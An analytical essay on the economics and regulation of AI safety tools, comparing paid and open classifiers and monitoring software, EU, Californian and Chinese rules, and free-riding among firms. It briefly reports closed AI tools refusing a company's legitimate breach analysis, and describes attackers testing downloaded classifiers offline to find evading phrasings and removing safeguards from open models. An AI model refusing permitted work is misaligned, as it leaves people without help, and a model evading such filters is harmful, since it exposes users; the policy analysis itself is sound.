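Suppose the seller with two plans, at $1,000 and $30,000 a year, could also serve 500 charities and hobby projects at no extra cost. Each would gain $300 a year from the tool, so both plans are too expensive for them. Cutting the cheaper plan to $300 would bring in $150,000 from these new customers but lose $630,000 from the 900 small deployers already paying $1,000. The seller will therefore leave the charities and hobby projects out, and society loses $150,000 of benefit each year.

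But if computing power and setup cost each charity $500 a year, all 500 charities will go without even a free tool. Shieldstral keeps this cost fairly low because it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 40 times as many parameters. Organisations also need the skill to run these tools. ROOST acknowledged in its roadmap that Coop was complex enough to deploy that it put off organisations that wanted to host it themselves, and made simpler deployment a goal for version 1.0. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, a sympathetic article, warns that even tools marketed as needing no programming require real training for complex uses.

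ROOST reports that one organisation estimated that its yearly spending on safety tools fell 95% after it moved to Coop. That organisation serves tens of millions of users, so it isn't one of the small deployers that can't afford paid tools. ROOST doesn't name it or say whether the estimate includes the staff who now run the software.

A small deployer can also pay someone else to run an open tool. The company Musubi, for example, has announced a managed service based on Coop. Such a service isn't free, but the seller has less power to raise the price because any other company can offer the same software.

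### Protection for other people

Abusers can use an unprotected platform to prepare attacks on other platforms. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* argues that when smaller platforms have basic protection, threats are less likely to develop there and later reach larger ones. Shared tools can also help people who use none of these platforms. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material contained too little information to locate the offence. Coop 1.0 automatically adds internet addresses to clearinghouse reports, which may help investigators find the child.

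The potential benefit is especially large when a deployer runs an open-weights model on its own machines. François and colleagues note that most closed models rented over the internet come with some built-in protection, such as filters on questions and answers. If the pharmacy switches to an open-weights model to keep medical details in-house, it loses those filters. The model still has its safety training, but nothing else checks its inputs or outputs unless the pharmacy installs a classifier. With a paid filter that runs on the seller's servers, the pharmacy would have to send the medical details out again.

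A safety tool's benefits to others are a reason to encourage its use, but making it free encourages use only to a limited extent. The stronger filter that the pharmacy turned down would have cost it an extra $5,000 a year and brought it $2,000 of benefit. If $4,000 of that cost was the licence fee, an open version would cost $1,000 and the pharmacy would adopt it. If the fee was only $2,000 and the rest went on machines and staff, an open version would still cost $3,000 and the pharmacy would still refuse. ROOST also acknowledges that smaller platforms might not know they need such tools, in which case they won't adopt them even if they are free.

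### What outsiders can inspect

Open weights offer some help to buyers who cannot tell a thorough filter from a careless one. Before relying on a downloaded classifier, the pharmacy can run 1,000 of its past questions through it, compare the results with its pharmacists' judgments and reject it if it does poorly. The pharmacy can do this without sending anybody's medical details to a supplier. François and colleagues add that deployers who control their own tools face less risk from unexpected updates.

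Fixed filters can also obstruct legitimate work. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems. Closed AI tools blocked the analysis because they couldn't distinguish the defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open-weights model on its own machines to examine more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the story because it sells chips that run such models, but a deployer able to change the filter's rules would have avoided the problem.

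Attackers can inspect open tools too. Someone who downloads a classifier can try different phrasings unnoticed until one gets through, whereas someone attacking a hosted service has to send every attempt to the supplier, which can count the attempts and close the account. François and colleagues quote the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a general consensus among security specialists that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often obtain the tools anyway. That experience applies imperfectly to classifiers, because programmers can often repair a flaw in ordinary code by changing a few lines, while a classifier may have many weak spots and need retraining to remove them.

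A better defence is to publish the tool but keep the settings private. Osprey's code is public, but each platform can keep its rules private. An attacker who downloads Shieldstral doesn't know which questions the pharmacy asks or what score triggers a block. This approach protects Qwen3Guard less, because its rules are built into weights that everyone shares.

Openness also achieves little unless competent people examine the tools. François and colleagues cite research that found that many tools in a public catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) relied on faulty or discredited methods to measure fairness or explain decisions.

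### Building the same thing once

According to ROOST's *Introducing Osprey V1.0*, safety teams keep solving the same problems, such as turning policies into enforceable rules and organising human review. The Osprey engine shows that they can share at least part of the solution. It handles more than 50 million events a day for users such as the social network Bluesky, which did not have to write its own.

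Bluesky still had to connect Osprey to its internal systems and write rules for the abuse it faces. Discord needed months of engineering to separate Osprey from its own systems before anyone else could use it. Every organisation stores its data differently, so those that adopt a shared tool avoid much of the programming but must still do most of the work of fitting it to their own systems. This helps explain why open monitoring tools are harder to adopt than open classifiers, which need only a piece of text and perhaps a rule.

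Publishing tools doesn't guarantee that people will stop duplicating them. François and colleagues observe that rapid growth in AI safety tools has produced many duplicates that often don't work together, and that developers who use open models suffer most from this. ROOST tries to reduce the problem by maintaining a small set of tools and, for now, leaving the development of new classifiers to others.

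If free safety tools succeed, thousands of deployers may come to depend on the same few. Hugging Face warns that blind spots become systemic when only a handful of actors design the rules. The same could happen with a free classifier if most deployers keep its example policy. Anyone who found a phrasing that got past the classifier at one pharmacy could then use the same phrasing at all the others.

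### Why companies give tools away, and for how long

A free safety tool can raise demand for something its maker sells. Suppose a provider spends $2 million building a filter and earns $40,000 a year from each customer of its main model. If the filter reassures 50 hesitant customers enough to sign up, their first year of revenue covers its cost. Mistral AI, which gives Shieldstral away, sells customised models and enterprise deployments. OpenAI says developers should have capable models and the tools to deploy them safely, and it presents its teen policies as support for people who use open-weights models. This motive can last as long as the main product sells, but it is weaker when the tool protects a rival's model equally well, as gpt-oss-safeguard does.

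A company may also hope to set a standard, so that other people's policies, training and software fit its products. For example, deployers who follow Hugging Face's instructions for gpt-oss-safeguard write their policies in a format OpenAI described. But Google is closing Perspective even though it became a standard in its field. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and a change in its own mission.

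Companies gain more reputation from releasing a safety tool than from maintaining it. OpenAI and ROOST presented gpt-oss-safeguard at the Paris Peace Forum, on a panel with the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa. A security fix three years later is unlikely to get similar attention. A company that visibly abandons a child-safety tool may face criticism, but it can gradually update the tool less often without announcing it.

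Free tools may also help companies forestall regulation. Mistral AI released Shieldstral as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and foundations that promotes open tools for AI security. In the alliance's launch announcement, NVIDIA asks policymakers to treat open models and security tools as defensive assets and warns against blanket restrictions. Greenberg reports in *Nvidia Launches Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety and Security* that the launch followed a letter in which technology leaders urged lawmakers not to over-regulate open models. This motive for releasing free tools could fade once lawmakers have made up their minds, and it doesn't explain every release. OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard months earlier and, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*, was absent when the alliance launched, as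 were Google and Anthropic.

A company's own need for an open tool is probably its most durable motive for contributing to it. Discord doesn't sell Osprey, but it now runs the version that outside contributors helped improve, and it gets their improvements for free. If Osprey decayed, Discord's own users would be at risk, so Discord has reason to keep contributing even without outside scrutiny.

OpenAI depends less on what it gave away. ROOST calls gpt-oss-safeguard a core component of OpenAI's safety systems, but OpenAI describes it as an open-weights implementation of an approach it uses internally in a separate tool, Safety Reasoner. OpenAI can therefore keep improving its own protection while the public version becomes outdated.

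## The case for requiring safety tools by law

Whether safety tools are sold or open sourced, deployers can choose not to use them. Supporters of a legal requirement argue that deployers shouldn't have that choice when other people bear most of the harm.

### Victims, rivals and lost records

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains why markets may produce too little safety. More than 100 experts contributed to the report. It makes no policy recommendations, so it supports the view that there is a problem for the law to address, but not necessarily the view that legal duties would solve it. It finds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. One of its examples is an AI system that makes intimate images of people who never agreed to them. The people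 harmed are not the system's customers. If the system's operator makes its money from such images, it wouldn't install a filter to block them, even a free one.

Competition can discourage companies from buying safety tools, even if they care about safety. Suppose ten online pharmacies compete on price, and a better safety filter would add 50 cents to the cost of each order. Customers can't see the filter, so a pharmacy that buys it alone must either charge more than its rivals or accept a smaller profit. If the law requires all ten to buy it, none can undercut the others by going without it. A report by Bengio and colleagues describes similar pressure on AI developers, which may lose market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for more testing. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the report finds little evidence on how well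 these work in the long term. However, a law can only equalise costs among the companies it reaches, so if three of the ten pharmacies operate from a country without the rule, they can still undercut the others.

The argument for compulsory records is different because missing records can't be created later. A pharmacy can replace a weak filter once it discovers the problem, but it can't recover a conversation that its chatbot never recorded. If the customer later comes to harm, investigators may never learn whether the chatbot gave dangerous advice, and other pharmacies that use the same model can't learn from the case. Deployers that expect to be at fault also have the most to gain from keeping no records. Aviation authorities require airliners to carry flight recorders for a similar reason, since recorders rarely help the passengers on a flight that crashes but can help prevent later crashes.

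### Duties before harm and liability after it

The main alternative to a duty is liability, under which the law lets companies choose their own precautions but makes them pay for harm they cause. Take the stronger filter that would cost the pharmacy an extra $5,000 a year and prevent $2,000 of harm to the pharmacy and $20,000 of harm to strangers. Let *p* be the share of the strangers' harm that the pharmacy would have to pay for. A pharmacy that considers only its own finances will buy the filter if

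2,000 + 20,000*p* > 5,000

which is true when *p* is more than 0.15. Liability can therefore work even if most victims never sue. It also leaves the pharmacy free to find a cheaper precaution that works equally well.

With AI, *p* may be very low. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. Responsibility is also divided among the model's developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user. The report mentions experts who still expect liability to play a key role in protecting victims, but describes it as uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

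Liability also works poorly when a company can cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a small deployer has $500,000 in assets and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the deployer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is only $500 a year. It would refuse to pay $5,000 a year for a filter that removed the risk. A law requiring the filter would solve this problem, and compulsory insurance might too.

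In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and that regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. The pharmacy knows far more than a ministry about which questions on medicines are dangerous, so liability suits detailed decisions about what to block. A regulator needs much less expertise to require a record of each conversation.

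A duty to keep records can also make liability work better. Suppose that without records, 5% of the harm to strangers leads to compensation. The stronger filter is then worth $3,000 to the pharmacy, which won't buy it. If records raise the share to 25%, the filter is worth $7,000 and the pharmacy will buy it, even though no law requires it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines the two approaches. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If a maker being sued fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. A maker that ignores such a rule therefore risks losing lawsuits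 as well as paying fines. The directive does not cover open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

### What different laws require

The laws below regulate different things: what a product must be able to do, what its maker may charge for, which methods a company must use and what a public body should supply.

| Law | Main requirement for safety tools | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging rules | High-risk systems must record events, and companies must keep the logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
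| EU AI Act, ban on abusive images | Providers must have adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must supply security updates free | 11 December 2027 |
| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | Large providers must offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| China's standard for generative AI services | Providers must use keyword lists and set tests | 1 November 2025 |
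| Proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse | A public centre would supply free detection technology | Proposed in May 2022 |

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, which carries the official text, such a system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when the system may have become dangerous or changed substantially, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. Article 12 lists the exact contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

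Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for deployers. Both must keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may be dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. Providers must separately monitor their systems after sale. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for their monitoring plans, but lawmakers have dropped that requirement, and the Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

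The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems that the Act lists by use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The lawmakers said they postponed the duties because of delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, confirms the new dates and reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published by then. Companies that follow the standards are presumed to comply with the law, so until the rest are published, they have to judge for themselves what a sufficient log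 is.

A provider that lawfully sold even one copy of a system before the relevant start date can keep selling copies of it without the new duties until the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Many ordinary chatbots fall outside the logging rules. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, but not answering a pharmacy's customers. The Act therefore doesn't normally require a pharmacy to record what its chatbot told a customer who asked how many tablets would be too many. It could if the chatbot counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that such products are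 high-risk too. But a companion app or a general chatbot that people ask for advice would usually remain outside the rules, although its conversations might be the only evidence of what went wrong.

Offering a system for free doesn't exempt its provider. The definition of a provider on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page covers anyone who supplies a system under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge".

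### What one employer would have to keep

Suppose the pharmacy receives 600 applications for 20 jobs in January 2028 and uses new software to score them. A manager reads only the 60 with the highest scores. This software is high-risk, although the same company's chatbot isn't. The supplier must build in the logging, and the supplier and the pharmacy must each keep the logs they control. The pharmacy must also assign a competent person to oversee the software and tell applicants that it is being used.

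The Act doesn't list what a log of this kind should contain. A record-keeping guide by the aai-institute advises basing the contents on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. For the pharmacy, a useful log might include the time, the software version, a code for each application, the score and the cut-off. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs and errors isn't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from how they divide the work. The pharmacy's log might show that an applicant scored 38 when the cut-off was 50, but not whether the manager could overrule the score or ever did. This is an argument about what the Act requires, and no court has settled it.

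If an applicant rejected in January complains in September, the six-month minimum for keeping logs has already passed. The pharmacy may still have had to keep the log, because the retention period must suit the system's purpose and complaints about unfair hiring can take longer than six months to emerge. But data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal details longer than they need them.

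The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. Logs wouldn't help the rejected applicant if nobody could retrieve them.

### Whether the vendor may charge for the log

The AI Act doesn't regulate the price of logging. A supplier can't sell the pharmacy a high-risk system that is unable to keep logs, so a cheap plan without logging would appear to break Article 12. But the supplier can raise the price of every plan to cover the cost, and can charge extra for conveniences such as storage beyond the required period. It is less clear whether a supplier may include the logging code in a cheap plan but lock it behind a paid licence key. The Act requires the system to "allow" logging, and without the key it wouldn't.

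This rule would stop the seller from using the log to separate large customers from small ones, because every plan would have to include it. But the rule covers only the events that Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record, so the seller might still be able to charge for a log of every change that administrators make to accounts.

The company that makes the hiring software may buy the logging feature from another company. The AI Act doesn't prevent a supplier such as Langfuse from charging for its controls over how long to keep records, because the maker of the hiring software is the one that must have a compliant system. The maker must also have a written agreement with its suppliers of tools and components that sets out the information and technical help they will provide. The 2026 amendment keeps an exemption for suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence.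 This protects volunteers from having to help every company that downloads their code, but it leaves those companies with no right to help under this rule.

If the pharmacy instead pastes the applications into a general-purpose chatbot, it gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose. That can make the pharmacy the legal provider of a high-risk system, with a duty to build in logging. It may then need features that its plan doesn't include, such as the conversation logs that OpenAI offers only on certain ChatGPT plans.

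The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help the new provider with documents and technical access, unless the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose chatbots could easily use this exception to avoid that duty. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft, a line in the terms of service may not be enough to keep their systems from being classified as high-risk. If so, they might have to meet the logging rules themselves.

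### Safeguards that must work

The AI Act comes closest to requiring content classifiers in a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers may not supply a system intended for this purpose. They also may not supply one that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

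This rule applies whether or not the system is high-risk. The amendment's introductory text lists filters and content classifiers among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and detecting abuse. Providers may choose among these, so one could comply without a separate classifier if its other measures worked well enough.

Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore can't install a filter in 2026 and leave it unchanged for years while attackers find ways round it. This is an advantage over a rule that names a particular tool. However, a small provider may not know what "adequate" means until an authority finds its safeguards inadequate.

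The amendment puts most of the burden on providers. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. An advertising agency that uses an image generator for ordinary posters doesn't break the ban, even if the generator lacks a filter or produces an illegal image by accident. This makes sense when the provider runs the system and can screen every image.

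This duty is harder to apply to open-weight models, because the provider can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The introductory text therefore requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the provider released the system. It also limits the provider's duty to attacks that don't need significant technical changes. Someone who retrains an open model to remove its safeguards would still break the law by using it to make the forbidden images, but the provider wouldn't necessarily be at fault.

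### Free updates and free detectors

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to distribute security updates without delay and free of charge. The only exception is for products tailored to one business customer, who may agree to different terms. Makers must normally deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

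Under this rule, a seller such as LiteLLM could still charge for a guaranteed response time, but couldn't withhold a finished security patch from customers on a cheaper plan. The rule probably doesn't cover all the updates that a content classifier needs. Repairing a flaw that attackers can exploit counts as a security update, but training the classifier to recognise a new kind of harmful request might not, in which case the maker could charge for it.

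The Cyber Resilience Act also requires products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data and changes to functions, where their risks call for it. Users must be able to opt out. This record is close to an administrators' audit log, which both LiteLLM and Langfuse reserve for paying customers. The Act doesn't require the log to be free, but it may make it harder to sell a cheap edition without one. The rule mainly covers products that customers install and the remote services those products depend on. It doesn't cover many cloud services, or open-source software whose makers don't earn money from it. Governments can also change what sellers charge for without passing a law, as when Microsoft made more of its security logs free after pressure from the US government.

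California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) requires large generative AI providers to offer a free tool that lets anyone, including people with no relationship to the provider, check whether its system created or altered an image, video or sound recording. A headteacher who receives a suspicious recording of a colleague can use the tool without buying anything. The law applies to providers whose systems are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Providers that don't comply face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

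Selling a detector would work badly here because the person who needs it often didn't choose the AI system and can't predict that they'll need a detector. But the law only requires each provider to detect material from its own system. If ten large providers each offer a detector, the headteacher may have to try all ten, and still can't rule out a smaller company's system. The law also doesn't cover text. The detectors rely on information the provider has placed in the file, such as hidden watermarks, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people can often remove or alter watermarks.

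### Prescribed methods in China

China's national standard *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* took effect on 1 November 2025. It is officially a recommended standard, but Chinese law requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment, and the authorities use the standard to judge them. Providers of these services therefore have little choice but to follow it.

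The standard requires providers to maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers ask the model a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. Two other sets of questions test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

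Compliance is easier to check against these numbers than against a duty to have "adequate" safeguards. The limit on wrong refusals is a particularly good idea because, without it, a provider could pass by refusing almost everything, leaving the pharmacy's careful customers without answers about their tablets. The other threshold is fairly lenient, since a model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000.

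Safety methods prescribed by law can become outdated. A keyword list might flag a patient who asks how to avoid an overdose, but miss someone who asks how many tablets it would take to never wake up. A modern classifier could tell the two apart, but if the law required a list of 10,000 keywords, the provider would still have to maintain it.

China's standard also shows the danger of letting a government define harm. Its forbidden categories include violence and discrimination, but also content that threatens state power or conflicts with "core socialist values", so the same filters that protect users can suppress political criticism. A duty to keep logs can create a similar risk if officials can easily demand people's private conversations.

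### Public supply of detection tools

A government can also reduce the cost of a safety tool by supplying it. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation against online child sexual abuse. Under the proposal, courts or independent authorities could order a messaging or hosting service to look for abuse material. A new EU centre would offer detection technology to these services free of charge, if necessary under reasonable licence conditions. Services could instead use other technology if it met the legal requirements.

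The centre would also maintain databases of indicators, such as digital fingerprints of known images, which open matching programs such as Meta's PDQ need in order to work. With public supply, taxpayers would pay for the technology and the databases, while services would still pay to run the technology and review what it finds.

The proposal has met strong opposition because the orders could cover private messages, including encrypted ones. In November 2025, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a negotiating position that left out compulsory detection. Without the orders, a service that doesn't want to look for abuse material could ignore the free tools.

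## Who underinvests and who free-rides

Suppose five firms could all use the same content classifier, which would cost $10 million to build and be worth $4 million to each. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but a firm that built it alone would lose $6 million. No firm will build it unless it can make the others pay.

The firms could agree to share the cost equally, so that each pays $2 million and ends up $2 million better off. But a firm that dropped out would gain the full $4 million if the other four went ahead at $2.5 million each. If a second firm dropped out too, the remaining three would pay about $3.3 million each and still gain slightly. If a third dropped out, the last two would not fund the classifier, because each would have to pay $5 million for something worth $4 million to it. With three firms paying, all five would still be better off than without the classifier,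 but each would rather be one of the two that ride free, and the talks may break down over which two those are.

Now suppose one firm values the classifier at $12 million, perhaps because journalists watch that firm more closely. It will build the classifier alone and gain $2 million, while the other four each get $4 million of benefit without paying. This does no harm in itself, because extra copies cost almost nothing, but the builder may underinvest in quality. Support for ten more languages might cost $3 million and be worth $2 million to the builder and $1 million to each of the others. The total benefit would be $6 million, twice the cost, but the builder will leave the languages out because it would lose $1 million by adding them. If it could charge the others $500,000 each for the new version, it would add them. Selling a shared tool can therefore improve it, as long as the price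 doesn't drive away users who would have benefited.

### Three ways to combine effort

How much firms underinvest also depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, building on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. The textbook chapter *Economics* retells Hirshleifer's story of an island where each family maintains its own section of the flood wall. The laziest family determines whether everyone stays dry, so safety depends on the weakest effort. In a city under missile attack, safety depends on the best defensive shot. When taxpayers fund an army, it depends on the sum of their efforts.

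In Varian's model, firm *i* makes an effort *x*ᵢ, which costs it *c*ᵢ per unit, and gains *v*ᵢ if the system works. *P* is the probability that the system works. It rises with the combined effort *F*, but each extra unit helps less than the one before. Firm *i*'s expected payoff is

*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

A firm acting alone increases its effort until the next unit would cost more than it brings in. For example, let *P*(*F*) = *F*/(1 + *F*) and let each unit of effort cost $1 million. A retailer that gains $9 million from a working system would put in 2 units of effort on its own, and a bank that gains $16 million would put in 3. The table shows what happens when they depend on the same system.

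| Case | Combined effort *F* | When each firm decides for itself | Best joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Bank 3, retailer 0; works 75% of the time | 4 in total; 80% |
| Weakest effort | min(*x*₁, *x*₂) | At most 2 each; 67% | About 2.5 each; 72% |
| Best effort | max(*x*₁, *x*₂) | Bank 3, retailer 0; 75% | 4 from one firm; 80% |

When the firms' efforts add up, the bank does all the work, because it supplies 3 units and the retailer wants only 2 in total. In general, the firm with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes and the others free-ride. That firm may not be the one that can do the work most cheaply. The bank would still do it all even if the retailer could do the same work for 25% less.

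The bank can also avoid the work by credibly announcing first that it will contribute nothing. The retailer will then put in 2 units of effort to protect itself. The bank's expected payoff is $10.7 million, compared with $9 million if it does the work, but the probability of success falls from 75% to 67%. A large company that publicly refuses to fund a shared tool may be making a similar calculation.

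Varian treats the best-effort case as equivalent to the sum, with the bank again doing everything. But this example has a second stable outcome, in which the retailer makes 2 units and the bank makes none. The bank would have to spend $3 million making all 3 units to improve on the retailer's work, for a benefit of only $1.3 million. If efforts added up, it could add just one unit to the retailer's 2. A mediocre shared tool can thus discourage others from building a better one, particularly if they can't reuse the existing work. Open source licences reduce this problem by letting newcomers build on the existing tool.

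Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, find another difficulty with best effort when identical firms decide at the same time. If no firm protects the system, every firm wants to, but once one does, all the others want to stop. Unless they can agree on who does the work, they can switch between protecting and not protecting forever.

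In the weakest-effort case, neither firm free-rides, because a firm that cuts its effort reduces its own protection. But neither gains by doing more than the other, so any matching levels from 0 to 2 are stable. The retailer sets the upper limit because it has less to lose. If the firms were identical, the highest stable level would also be the best for them jointly, however many there were, but they would have to trust each other to reach it. If each of 100 firms has an independent 1% chance of doing nothing, there is a 63% chance that at least one does nothing. Grossklags and colleagues find that even a slight suspicion that one firm will do nothing can lead all of them to give up on shared protection and just limit their own losses, for example by keeping backups.

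### Can one classifier serve everyone?

Content classifiers are a best-effort case only if a classifier that works well for one deployer also works well for the others. If so, a thousand deployers can copy the best one and ignore the rest.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32,460 samples covering 15 kinds of harm, from hate speech to AI agents that break their instructions. It rated classifiers by F1 score, which combines how much harm a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. The best open classifier tested, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 80% at separating safe from unsafe content without further training. But no classifier scored above 41% at naming the right kind of harm, averaged across the categories. These scores were low partly because each classifier had learned a different list of harms, so the test's labels were unfamiliar.

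Further training on the benchmark raised Qwen3Guard-8B's score for separating safe from unsafe content to 91%, but the model scored only 37% on two datasets left out of the training. Llama Guard 3's score fell from 90% to 66%. A deployer whose customers write differently from the people in the training data could therefore get much worse protection than the published scores suggest.

The researchers' own system first identifies the kind of danger a conversation might involve, then sends the conversation to one or more of five specialist classifiers. It performed only slightly better than the best single classifiers, even on the unfamiliar datasets. Its main advantage is that developers can add a specialist for a new threat without retraining the others. Different organisations could each contribute a specialist, such as a bank for fraud or a hospital for medical advice. The shared tool would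 then depend more on the sum of their efforts than on one leading contributor.

A classifier trained on one content policy can also fail under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes image classifiers trained on one of five policies and tested on all five. After standard training on the policy at one end of the range, a classifier labelled everything safe and scored 0% on the other four. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, gave better results with the same data, so the failure isn't inevitable. Classifiers such as Shieldstral, which take the deployer's written policy as input, are designed to avoid the problem.

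The best-effort case therefore fits the general part of a classifier, which one organisation can build and everyone can copy, but not the rules and test examples that adapt it to a pharmacy or a bank. Sharing the general part avoids paying to build it many times, as would happen if a law made every deployer build its own classifier. The adaptation mostly benefits the deployer that needs it, so a company can sell this service without much risk of free riding.

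### Misuse of the least protected service

Someone who wants to use AI to do harm needs only one system that will help. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that, in fraud tests, the amount of help given generally depended more on the choice of model than on other factors, and that weakly protected models gave more.

In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised images of women. Within days, these images outnumbered those in the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that X restricted the feature on 14 January, but that the standalone Grok app reportedly still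 produced such images. The restriction on X therefore didn't prevent misuse of the same AI in the app. The episode shows that misuse can be concentrated on a weakly protected service, but it doesn't prove that people went there because other services had refused them. Many may have used Grok because it was already in front of them.

Misuse fits the "weakest target" game described by Grossklags and colleagues better than Varian's weakest-effort case, because a failure at one service doesn't bring down the others. In this game, attackers hit only the least protected firm, so each firm wants to be slightly better protected than the worst. Firms keep raising their protection until one decides that it costs too much and cuts back, which lets the others spend less too. If attackers always succeed against the weakest firm, no set of fixed protection levels is stable. If strong protection can stop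 them, full protection by everyone can be stable, provided that it costs each firm no more than limiting its own losses.

However, firms compete to be safer only when they suffer from the attacks themselves. A company whose image generator harms strangers has little reason to be safer than its rivals. For the victim, this is a weakest-effort case, because it makes no difference which service produced the image.

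Not everyone tempted to misuse AI will search for the weakest service. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares two open releases of the same model, one with safeguards that a skilled user can remove. The safeguards can still be worthwhile because they deter opportunists. Suppose opportunistic misuse causes $10 million of harm a year and removable safeguards would prevent 30% of it. Other things being equal, they would be worth having if they cost legitimate users less than $3 million a year in lost time and refused requests. Protecting most services can therefore reduce harm even if a few remain open to abuse.

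Operators of the worst services have little reason to use safety tools, whether the tools are sold or given away. The argument for a legal minimum is therefore strongest for these services, though a law helps less if the weakest service is outside its reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem between countries, which may be reluctant to slow development for safety if they think others aren't taking comparable measures.

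Varian's analysis of liability also supports a common standard when safety depends on the weakest effort. If the retailer always had to compensate the bank fully for a failure, the bank would have no reason to protect itself, even though the system needs its effort too. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its effort fell below a level the court considers adequate. If the court chose about 2.5 units in the earlier example, each firm would want to comply as long as it expected the other to. The standard would also give both firms the same level to aim for, out of the many that are stable.

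### Pooling reports of incidents

Monitoring produces reports of attacks and failures that can help other companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that responsible AI developers and deployers keep detailed logs of their own systems' failures, but these records remain separate, so nobody sees the full range of failures. If ten companies each independently notice 20% of new attack methods, pooling their reports would let every one of them know about roughly 89%.

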